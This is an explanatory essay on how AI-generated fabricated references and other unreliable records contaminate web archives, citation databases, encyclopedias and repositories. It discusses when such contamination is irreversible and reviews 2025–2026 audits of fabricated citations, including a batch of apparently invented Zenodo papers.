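# Irreversible contamination of shared knowledge stores by AI

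## What is a shared knowledge store, and what counts as contaminating it?

A shared knowledge store is a collection of records that many people consult and few can verify for themselves. The main examples are web archives, citation databases, encyclopedias and databases of genetic sequences. People use them to find out what a web page once contained, whether a paper exists or what a gene does, and they rarely check the records they find. A store is contaminated when unreliable or untraceable records enter it and users cannot readily tell them from sound ones.

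Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (a document's unique identifier) did not lead to the preprint (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*).

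One of the dental paper's authors traced the reference to a suggestion from ChatGPT, and the journal corrected it in March. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from its training data, a very large body of existing text. The model can produce a reference that looks plausible but doesn't match any real work. Researchers call such invented output a hallucination.

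### Who fills the stores and who checks them

In *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom (2005) divide control over a shared collection into separate rights, including the rights to use it, add to it, remove one's own items and manage the whole. How easily bad records get into a store depends largely on who has the right to add to it and whether anyone reviews items before they go in.

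A web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine sends out crawlers, programs that follow links and save a dated copy of each page they reach. Anyone can also ask it to save a page. Nobody checks whether the pages are true, so a saved copy is evidence only that a given address served given content on a given date, which is what historians, journalists and lawyers want from the archive. Other people use archived pages in bulk as a sample of human writing, and language model developers have drawn much of their training data from such collections.

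Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and most changes go live before anybody reviews them. Volunteers patrol recent edits, ask for published sources and can restore any earlier version of a page. In a traditional encyclopedia, editors check each article before readers see it. In a scientific repository such as GenBank, the American database of genetic sequences, laboratories deposit their own data. Staff and software look for formal faults and obvious anomalies, but they cannot repeat the experiment. Biologists who sequence a new gene compare it with existing records and often copy the description of the closest match.

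Citation databases are odder because hardly anyone adds to them on purpose. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, describes four steps. The database collects a set of works, mostly journal articles, and extracts the reference list from each. It then tries to match every reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches to produce the citation counts that researchers use to gauge influence. Matching is the hard part because authors misspell names and abbreviate journal titles inconsistently. Matching too strictly deprives real papers of citations, while matching too loosely credits them with references to other works or to works that don't exist. Cabanac presumably got his notice because of a loose match.

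Databases differ in how they handle references that match no document they have on record. Google Scholar creates a citation-only entry for at least some of them, which it infers entirely from other papers' reference lists. A book that exists only in print can legitimately have such an entry, and some of Tay's blog posts do too. But an invented title can also have one and then collect citations like a real work. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two free databases, appear to show only references they can match to a work they hold.

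So any author whose paper Google Scholar indexes can add a record to it by typing a reference. The journal's editors and reviewers are best placed to stop a bad reference, but Tay thinks they rarely check that cited works exist. The five large publishers in Naddaf and Quill's investigation all say they check references. Both claims may be true if the publishers check formatting and working DOIs more than whether the works exist.

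### What the definition takes in

To contaminate a store, a record must be unreliable or lack provenance, meaning evidence of who or what made it, when, and from what. Users must also be unable to spot it with the effort they normally spend, and language models make the most difference to this second condition. Naddaf and Quill examine a reference that a model generated in a 2025 experiment, to a nonexistent review of single-session mental health interventions in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed first author has published on that subject and with the listed co-authors, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI begins as the journal's real DOIs do.

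Whether a record counts as unreliable depends on what the store is meant to record. When a web archive saves a page full of falsehoods, its record is reliable, because the page did contain them. The same page would contaminate an encyclopedia if somebody copied its claims in as fact.

Fabricated references differ from ordinary citation errors, which were common long before ChatGPT. A wrong year or a misspelled name usually still leaves a document for the reader to find, whereas a fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Some cases are hard to classify, including Cabanac's, because a real preprint lay somewhere behind the reference. When *Nature*'s reporters checked by hand the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample, they could not reach a conclusion on 13 of them, in some cases because the mismatches could plausibly have been human mistakes.

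A record can be unsound even if a human wrote it. Tay examined a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar and found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Tay does not fully trust those dates because the papers are of such poor quality. Still, people can misremember a title or confuse two papers without using software, and the resulting errors are just as bad for the store.

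Deletion and link rot (links that stop working as pages move or vanish) remove records, which is different from contaminating the store. In Hess and Ostrom's list of bad outcomes in a knowledge commons, lack of quality control counts as pollution, while withdrawal of information counts as instability, degradation and depletion. A reader who finds a dead link knows that something is missing, but a fabricated record gives no such warning.

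A store is biased when some genuine records are more likely to get in than others. Journals prefer positive findings, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), so the published trials of a drug can overstate its benefit even when each trial took place as described. Misinformation can do a great deal of harm without contaminating a store. A rumour on social media becomes contamination only when somebody adds it to an encyclopedia, a database or another source that later readers will consult as an established record.

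### Three forms of contamination

The clearest form of contamination is a false record, such as a fabricated reference in a journal article or a citation-only entry that a database creates from that reference.

Records of unknown provenance may still be true. Suppose a fluent, unsourced paragraph about a river appears in a small-language edition of an encyclopedia, and nobody can say whether a local editor wrote it or someone pasted it from a chatbot. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, warn that AI-generated text often looks convincing even where it contains substantial errors, and that small communities such as minority-language editors have very little time to check it. Even if the paragraph is entirely correct, an editor who wants to be sure has to redo the research.

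The remaining form is a changed mix of records, which spoils statistics that people draw from the store even if no single record is false. Take a linguist who counts a word in dated web pages to learn how often people use it. Say that people use it *h* times per million words, that language models use it *m* times, and that models wrote a share *s* of the text. The linguist will observe

(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*.

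With illustrative values of 10 for *h*, 100 for *m* and one tenth for *s*, the count is 19 per million. Usage seems to have nearly doubled, though human writers use the word as often as before. If the pages carried reliable labels, the linguist could set aside the machine-written ones and recover the 10. Without labels, the linguist has one observed number and at least two unknowns. Lost provenance therefore makes the changed mix hard to correct, even though the loss looks harmless in any single record. Citation counts are distorted in a similar way when loose matching credits a real paper with references that a model made up.

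### In what sense a store is a commons

A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a pasture or a fishery. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) popularized the argument that herders who share a pasture will each keep adding animals until together they ruin it. Knowledge does not run out this way, because someone who teaches a fact still knows it. Rufus Pollock concludes in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that overuse cannot destroy a knowledge commons.

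Reading does not use up knowledge, but it does use bandwidth, which somebody has to pay for. Hess and Ostrom distinguish the ideas in a knowledge commons from the artifacts that express them, such as articles and databases, and from the facilities that store the artifacts. The facilities can get crowded. According to Noroozian and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic and had at times made it hard to serve human readers.

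Contamination fits a different passage of Hardin's essay, the one on pollution. Hardin described pollution as the tragedy in reverse, because it involves "putting something in" to the commons, whereas the herders take something out. Pollock's objection is about use, so it doesn't apply to this argument.

Bad records use up the labour available for checking. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that a paper is produced once, but every reviewer and reader who wants to verify it must do that work separately. Science can filter its literature only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what scientists can give. The work of writing a plausible paper long kept that number down, but AI has removed much of that work without making checking correspondingly easier. Ma doubts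 that better models alone will solve the problem, since paper mills (businesses that sell authorship) and careless authors can keep using unreliable ones as long as plausible papers bring rewards.

Contamination also makes reliable records harder to use. When readers can no longer trust references, they have to check them all, and most of the effort goes into references that turn out to be fine. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she now runs submissions through plagiarism software to find odd references and looks up the suspicious ones by hand, which she did not do before 2025.

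However, Ma's imbalance is probably milder for references than for whole papers. Ma is concerned with whether a paper's claims follow from its evidence, which can take an expert many hours to check. Checking whether a cited work exists takes much less effort, and software can do a good part of it.

Somebody still has to do the checking. Pollock thinks the commons comparison is most useful for shared work of this kind, where each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. If one sentry in ten takes a nap, the city is still safe, but if all ten do, it is in danger. There may also be fewer people to do the checking. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available.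 The study didn't measure checking specifically, but the same volunteers tend to post and check answers on a site of that kind.

### What people have meant by "epistemic pollution"

Many writers call this kind of problem "epistemic pollution" ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge"), but they mean rather different things by it. In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, Buzzell (2023) says that Kim Sterelny suggested the idea in work from 2003 and 2006, and that Levy and Shane Ryan are the philosophers who developed it furthest.

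Some accounts treat things other than records as pollutants. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013) applied the words "pollution or contamination" to the cultural meanings that turn a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a daughter against HPV, into a badge of group loyalty. Levy writes about the signs by which lay people recognise an expert. Climate change deniers set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of the real panel's, and drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material made to look like peer-reviewed journals. Such mimicry makes real expertise harder to recognise, and once people know about it they trust genuine experts less. Levy's category is also much wider than contamination, since it includes publication bias and even sound studies that an industry promotes selectively.

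Levy concludes that repairing the information environment matters more than training individuals to think critically. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, find that approach attractive at first sight but reject Levy's reason for it. They maintain in their subtitle that uncritical deference to authority is "still irrational".

Other authors focus on the polluter. Ryan, in *Epistemic environmentalism*, proposes a public register of epistemic polluters, which would list experts and certain institutions that testify dishonestly. Lamy and Beyneix, in *Fighting fake news with extended CSR*, describe a company's epistemic pollution as the false or questionable information it has allowed to circulate. They want companies to account for it as they do for environmental damage.

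With generative AI, the phrase has come to refer more to the records themselves. *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution* (Acquier and Cossey, 2025) defines it as the degradation of the knowledge ecosystem "through low-quality, misleading, or fabricated information". Its example is a pseudo-scientific article that disputed the human causes of climate change and listed Grok 3, a language model, among its authors. The philosopher Adam Carter opened a January 2026 talk with the same worry, according to the University of Glasgow's *Information Integrity Insights Sessions* (2026). He names language models, social media and online news as technologies that have widened access to knowledge but also degraded the places where people look for it.

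Ma's definition comes closest to describing the contamination of a shared knowledge store. It covers artifacts that look like legitimate scientific contributions but are unreliable, and that accumulate in the literature and in related systems such as preprint repositories and citation graphs. Ma distinguishes this from fraud, because much of the material is merely careless, and from public misinformation, because it damages what scientists themselves work with. The definition covers only science, so it largely excludes encyclopedias and general web archives.

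Buzzell considers something a pollutant when human action has newly introduced it to an environment, it does harm past some level, the harm threatens a larger interest, and at some level of contribution it becomes fair to make people stop. On this account, falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a sudden flood of generated stories in a fan fiction community deceives nobody about the facts, but it automates a scarce skill and leaves members with more stories than they can discuss, few of them worth discussing.

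Buzzell takes the idea of such levels partly from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who called pollution an accumulative harm, in which a single act usually does little or no damage and whoever pushes the total over the limit is no guiltier than those who contributed earlier. Feinberg concluded that a contribution is wrongful only if it breaks an authoritative scheme that sets how much each party may emit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits of this kind for ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists had made this possible by working out how much ultraviolet light the ozone layer normally lets through and at what point a change would be dangerous. Buzzell argues that comparable rules for information would need the same groundwork, starting with an account of how much falsehood a healthy system can sustain.

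## When is a harm irreversible?

How much falsehood a store can sustain depends partly on whether anyone can remove it. An editor can delete some bad records within minutes, but others may stay permanently. "Irreversible" is hard to define exactly, though it seems to fit the records that stay.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can never use the land for something else that May. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how people describe it. A false entry in Google Scholar is reversible if described as an error in the database, which Google could correct tomorrow, but irreversible if described as something Google Scholar displayed on 3 March.

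Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, also describe the opposite problem. Given enough time, energy and money, somebody could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would count as irreversible. They propose asking for whom a change is irreversible, given what those people can do, what they value and what resources they have. For example, soil forms again over geological time, but that is too slow to help farmers whose soil has washed away.

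On this view, reversibility is a matter of degree, though it can drop suddenly. A community may be able to repair damage that no single member can, and a national government may be able to repair what the community cannot. Volunteers at a large encyclopedia might check a hundred doubtful articles in a weekend, while the few editors of a small-language edition might never be able to check them all. Pols and Romijn also observe that one harm can make the next harder to reverse, because it leaves people with fewer resources for repairs. If volunteers get tired of removing bad entries and leave, later bad entries will last longer.

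Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on how long people are prepared to wait. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two definitions. Under the older one, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself did. Under the newer one, it is irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the timescale of interest. The older definition would work badly for records because an author can paste in a fabricated reference in seconds, so even an error that an editor fixes the same afternoon would count as irreversible. Records also don't recover naturally, so somebody has to correct them. The newer definition requires people to specify the period they care about, which may be a week for a doctor consulting a guideline or a century for a historian.

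Many scientists write about irreversibility without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part, and about three quarters of them gave no definition. Some articles used "irreversible" for changes that can't be reversed on a human timescale. Others used it in an absolute sense, for outcomes such as extinction that can never be undone.

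### The senses in use

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each, he asks what sort of thing it applies to and whether it only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is the least useful for deciding what to protect, because it covers stirring milk into coffee as well as burning down a library. Buhr and colleagues note that irreversibility is normal for matter at any scale people can see, and that perfectly reversible processes do not occur in the real world.

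People who write about harm usually use "irreversible" in a narrower sense, sometimes to mean that restoration is impossible. For example, if air pollution kills 200 people a year, no later policy can bring them back.

More often, "irreversible" means that restoration is possible but costs too much. Sunstein thinks there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a range of costs, because people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. In this sense, whether a harm is irreversible depends partly on a judgement. Buhr and colleagues observe that when officials call damage irreversible, they may mean that the people involved have judged it too costly to reverse. That judgement can change even if the damage doesn't. For example, if software made references easy to check, a literature full of invented ones could stop counting as irreversibly contaminated,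 though cleaning it would still be tedious.

Economists call spending irreversible, or a sunk cost, when nobody can recover it. A firm cannot get back what it spends on advertising, and it can resell its office computers only at a loss, but it can withdraw a bank deposit in full. This sense of the word applies to precautions as well as to harms. A publisher that builds an expensive system for screening references cannot recover the money, even if fabricated references turn out to be rare. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, noting that cutting emissions uses up capital that nobody can recoup and that moving from fossil fuels to nuclear power brings irreversible risks of its own.

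Finally, people may call a harm irreversible because something unique has been lost. Sunstein uses an example from environmental ethics, a wild river that people value for its origins and history. An artificial watercourse along the same route would not be an adequate substitute. Pols and Romijn argue that whether a replacement is adequate depends on what people want from the thing. If a guest breaks your snail tongs and buys you new ones, you have lost nothing you cared about, because you only wanted tongs that worked. But a community that loses a sacred grove may not accept a newly planted one, even if its trees are healthy.

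### Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein argues that environmentalists who stress irreversibility are best understood as having in mind either option value, an idea from economics, or incommensurable loss, an idea from ethics.

Sunstein's main example of option value is climate change. When he wrote in 2008, projections of warming by 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 degrees Celsius, and experts disagreed about how much harm any given rise would do. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so if governments waited for better information, it might arrive too late to use. Early cuts in emissions keep open the chance to use it, and the judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein quotes, describes them as "purchasing an option". If warming turns out to be severe, governments can limit it at lower cost than if they had done nothing. If it turns out to be mild, they have paid for flexibility they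 didn't need, like an investor who pays for the right to buy a share and then doesn't buy it.

The argument works only if the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Sunstein takes these conditions from the economist Anthony Fisher. When they hold, it is worth paying extra, called the irreversibility premium, to avoid the irreversible choice. Paying it secures quasi-option value, the value of being able to use later information. The size of the premium depends on the details, and it falls to zero if there is nothing left to learn.

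The same reasoning applies beyond the environment. Sunstein suggests that where divorce is difficult, people will do more to keep their options open before marrying. His later paper, *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), extends both of his conceptions to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

Sunstein's example of incommensurable loss is the extinction of a species. When people call the loss of the tiger irreversible, Sunstein thinks, they mean that a tiger species is a different sort of thing from money or anything else they might get in exchange, not merely that the loss would be grave and compensation expensive. His earlier paper, *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), defined goods as incommensurable when people do not assess them on a single metric. He distinguished this from the related claim that there are many kinds of value that do not reduce to one larger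 value.

Something can be incommensurable and still have finite value. People will give up money to protect an endangered species, and they will travel to see a friend, but only up to a point in each case. Sunstein accepts that such trade-offs are unavoidable and that they put at least an implicit price on what people give up. He rejects the further belief that someone who has paid the price has lost nothing.

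Option value can in principle set a premium, because flexibility is worth at most the estimated difference between how the decision would turn out with the later information and without it. The idea of incommensurable loss cannot set one, because it is a claim about what figures leave out. Someone who learns that a species is not interchangeable with a billion dollars still does not know whether to spend a million dollars on saving it or ten billion. Precautions can destroy unique things too, so the idea doesn't always favour taking them. Sunstein concedes that it is hard to put into practice, and thinks it mainly helps people see more vividly why they cannot dismiss some losses as mere costs.

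A society can give irreversible losses priority without putting a value on them. Doorn (2018), in *Distributing Risks*, proposes that a society should first allocate the risks of irreversible loss according to people's needs. Once it has reached some threshold, it should distribute the remaining risks to minimize the total badness of the losses. Doorn counts it as an advantage that nobody has to add incommensurable values together. But the priority comes from a principle about need, which someone could accept or reject whatever their view of incommensurability.

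### Is older human writing unique in the way a species is?

One could compare the text people wrote before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to an endangered species that machine-written text is wiping out. The comparison is partly apt, because the supply of that older text is fixed and, for some purposes, it has no good substitute. For example, a linguist who wants to know how people wrote before they had read much chatbot prose cannot find out from people writing in 2026.

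But contamination differs from extinction because adding new text does not destroy the old text. Digital text is also easy to copy exactly, and the copy is as good as the original for nearly every purpose. If a library holds a copy from 2021 offline, nothing that later enters the live web can alter it. Such a copy is a clean baseline, a copy or dated snapshot known to predate the contamination. The older record is in danger only if every copy disappears, or if the copies lose their dates and nobody can tell them from later material. Keeping several dated copies in different places protects against both and is much easier than preserving a species.

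A clean baseline only has to predate the contamination somebody wants to remove. It can contain other errors, and one from before ChatGPT may still hold some fabricated references.

Writing since 2022 is a better candidate for a unique loss. Unless someone recorded at the time which pages people wrote and which models wrote, nobody can fully work this out later. Researchers could partly fill the gap with text of known origin, such as handwritten exam scripts, but exam answers are a poor guide to how people write to their friends. Failing to make a record while it was possible is more like Sunstein's lost afternoon of tennis than an extinction, though the lost information may matter far more.

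How much uniqueness matters also depends on the store. Few people value a citation database for its own sake, so if someone rebuilt it with the right counts, its users would have everything they wanted, as with the snail tongs. A web archive is closer to the sacred grove, because some of its readers want the words that real people wrote, and a statistically faithful imitation would be worthless to them.

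*Irreversible loss* (Spiekermann, 2022) gives two reasons to care about such losses that do not depend on keeping options open. People have reason to care that some goods outlast them, and the present generation may have duties to later ones. Both reasons apply much more to the archive than to the citation counts.

### Irreversible but trivial

Irreversibility justifies precaution only if the change is for the worse and large enough to matter. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. The same is true of losing a very small forest with no wildlife, even if it could never grow back. Some irreversible changes are good, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example.

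Sunstein compares irreversibility, at first glance, to an amplifier. A bad record that misleads *d* people a year and stays in place for *T* years misleads *d* × *T* people in all, so the total grows with time. A wrong page number in an obscure bibliography might mislead one reader every ten years, or ten over a century. A wrong drug dose on a popular medical site might mislead a thousand people in one day before somebody corrects it. The drug dose does far more harm, even though the page number is much closer to being irreversible.

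Because of option value, irreversibility is more than one ingredient of a harm's seriousness and needs its own principle. If two harms have the same expected size but one also takes away the chance to act on later information, there is a reason to do more to avoid that one.

### Four questions for a contaminated store

For a knowledge store, the most useful sense of irreversibility is the practical one. Contamination is irreversible in practice when nobody can restore the store within the period that matters without spending more money, labour and time, or wrongly removing more sound records, than anyone would accept.

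*Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test*, a paper on nuclear waste, calls a technology reversible only if its further development and use can be stopped and its undesirable consequences can be undone. The paper concludes that deep burial of highly radioactive waste does not qualify. Applying these two conditions to contamination of shared knowledge stores raises four questions.

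Deleting everything that a fairly accurate detector flags can remove more sound records than bad ones. Suppose a store holds a million records, of which 10,000 are bad, and a detector catches 90 percent of the bad records but also flags 2 percent of the sound ones. If the store's staff delete every flagged record, they remove 9,000 bad records and 19,800 sound ones, and leave 1,000 bad records in place. Without an independent check, they will not know how many bad records they missed. Sunstein (2018) acknowledges a similar difficulty in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, saying that outsiders may never know whether a repair is enough.

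If a clean baseline exists, staff can compare the store with it, or revert to it even when they cannot identify each bad record. Reverting loses every good record added since then, so the baseline becomes less useful as it ages. If staff have no baseline and cannot find the bad records, they cannot restore the store.

**Have copies spread beyond the store?** The staff of a database can correct their own records, but they usually can't correct copies in other databases, printed books or files on people's computers. If the database takes in material from those places, the bad record may come back.

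**Have people already made decisions based on the bad records?** Correcting a record changes what later readers will see, but it doesn't help anyone who has already acted on the bad version.

Vandalism of an encyclopedia page is usually easy to reverse. Suppose a vandal writes that a living chemist has died. A volunteer notices the edit within the hour and restores the previous version, which is the clean baseline. A few websites may repeat the claim for a day or two, but with luck nobody will have acted on it.

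The damage is much harder to reverse if the vandal instead changes a town's population by a few hundred and nobody notices for six years, even though the edit is just as easy to make and the store is the same. The old version is still in the page's history, but someone has to suspect the figure before they will look there. By then local newspapers may have printed the wrong number, and a careful editor who looks for a published source will find one that supports it.

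Suppose that fifty papers, in thirty journals, cite the same invented article. Searching for its title would find most of them, but would miss those that cite it with altered wording. A clean baseline is of limited help because Google could delete its citation-only entry for the article, but the entry could return as long as the fifty reference lists stay as they are. To remove the cause, thirty journals would have to issue corrections, and some authors would have to find another source for their claims or withdraw them.

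Correcting a false reference is not technically difficult. The *International Dental Journal* corrected its false reference to Cabanac's work within a few months. But no single person has the authority to correct all fifty papers, and few editors would prioritize it, so the contamination may well be irreversible in practice. If each paper cited the reference only to support a passing remark, the harm is also close to Sunstein's example of the wisdom tooth, irreversible but not serious. It becomes serious if researchers or funders rely on the claim the reference appears to support.

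A medical guideline is nearly the reverse. Suppose a committee recommends a drug because of a review article that reports trials that never took place. Once somebody exposes the review, the committee knows which document caused the error. It still has the previous guideline, and the genuine trials are still in the literature. The recommendation will have spread to hospital protocols, textbooks and prescribing software, but hospitals have strong reasons to update their copies, and the committee can write to them. The written record could be corrected within a year.

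Correcting the guideline does not undo the harm to patients. Suppose doctors treat 10,000 people a year under the guideline, and the drug causes a serious, permanent injury in one of every thousand, or ten people a year. If the committee withdraws the recommendation after three years, it prevents further injuries, but thirty people have already been hurt.

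## How much fabricated material has entered the scholarly record?

The work needed to correct the scholarly record depends on how many fabricated references it contains, and until recently nobody had a good estimate. In 2024 Jutta Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for stock phrases that ChatGPT leaves in its answers, and found 139 papers whose authors had apparently used it without saying so. This method finds only papers that still contain those phrases.

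Researchers now mostly measure the problem by counting fabricated references, because software can check whether a cited work exists. Their estimates for 2025 range from about one reference in 50 to one in several thousand, depending on the collection and the method. Even the low estimates amount to thousands of fabricated references, and the numbers are rising.

### Two large audits

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, from the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a 10 percent random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

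The team first searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then set aside references to non-academic sources, and the team re-extracted the remaining titles more carefully. That left 1.54 percent without a match, which they searched for on Google Scholar.

Some of the references that still had no match were to real works missing from the databases, or had titles that the software had garbled. Zhao and colleagues do not try to separate these from fabricated references. Because the unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, they treat that level as ordinary error and count only the excess above it as fabricated. For example, if 1.0 percent of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4 percent had none in some later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4 percent. This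 method assumes that the rate of ordinary errors stayed the same. If authors had begun citing more obscure works for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be too high.

| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, has by far the highest rate. But nearly two thirds of the total come from PubMed Central, where the papers have been peer reviewed. The data stop in August 2025. Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for the whole year. They think the true number is probably higher, because they compared only titles, allowed for misspellings, and accepted a title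 as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even if there was no document behind it.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fabricated references in 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central had added between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in those papers, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical literature. Their software compared each reference with the record at its number. When the two disagreed, it filtered out formatting errors and searched four databases for the cited title. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four databases contained the title.

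One study flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one flagged reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked 500 entries blind and put the method's precision at 91 percent, so about 360 of the flagged references may be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the method missed.

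Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that, at the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, or all but about 45. Many of the papers were only months old, though, and the publishers probably did not know about most of the cases, so the figure may reflect how rarely anyone notices fake citations more than unwillingness to correct them.

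### Why the two audits give different figures

Zhao's estimate of the share of references in PubMed Central that are fabricated is about twenty times higher than the share implied by Topaz's audit of the same archive. Zhao's estimate is 0.27 percent. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013 percent of the references were fabricated. Topaz's figure of one in 277, or 0.36 percent, is not comparable with Zhao's because it is a share of papers.

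Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit included a fabricated reference only if it carried another identifier, usually a real paper's. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers' software often attaches these identifiers by loose matching, and that the most blatant inventions are among the references without one.

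Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references that had no identifier, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. That description could be right, but if just one in a thousand of those references were fabricated, there would be another 28,500 fabricated references, seven times the published count.

The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, made up mostly of cases that would survive a manual check. Zhao's figure is an estimate of the total and could be too high or too low. Both show the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024.

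Some specialists doubt that either kind of count measures what matters most. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" because it treats a reference that supports a paper's conclusions the same as one in a passing remark. He told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased references to real works are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them well. Zhao and colleagues also think that citing real works for claims they do not make is more common than citing invented ones. If so, the counts cover only the most visible part of the contamination.

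### Many papers with one or two each

Judging by the large audits, fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers rather than produced mostly by a few reckless authors, so journals could not solve the problem by removing a small number of papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. In the *Lancet* audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references. Exceptions include a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, many of them credited to real urologists.

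Papers with fabricated references come disproportionately from inexperienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, and about a third had published none. By 2025 they had caught up in output, so the people most likely to introduce fabricated references were also producing papers much faster than before. The invented works tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. Credited names that matched real people belonged to researchers with, on average, 69 percent more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

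Existing checks stop only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, and 78.8 percent of the fabricated references were in manuscripts it accepted.

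Journals also removed few of the fabricated references that reached them. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. Rates were noticeably lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no consistent pattern in between.

### Invented authors with real DOIs

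On Zenodo, a repository that the physics laboratory CERN operates, somebody seems to have invented whole papers rather than just references to them.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked language models to make up experts and noticed that each family of models tended to repeat certain names. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers. Searching the web for these names, the researchers found them on staff pages, in customer testimonials and on academic papers. Real people have these names too, but Brzozowski and Chung could find nobody who matched the name, field and institution given.

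Some of the papers named the *Journal of Functional Materials* or the *Journal of Computer Engineering* as their source. Neither title is in Crossref, the registry that most journals use for their DOIs. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for the two titles and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 all had working Zenodo DOIs. Their most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the search did not include her name.

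These records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but uploaders to Zenodo can enter any date. Zenodo also registers each new DOI with an organisation called DataCite, whose server records the time of registration, which uploaders cannot change. For 99 percent of the records, that time was in March or April 2026. About 25 records were uploaded each day for sixty days, which suggests that a program was uploading them.

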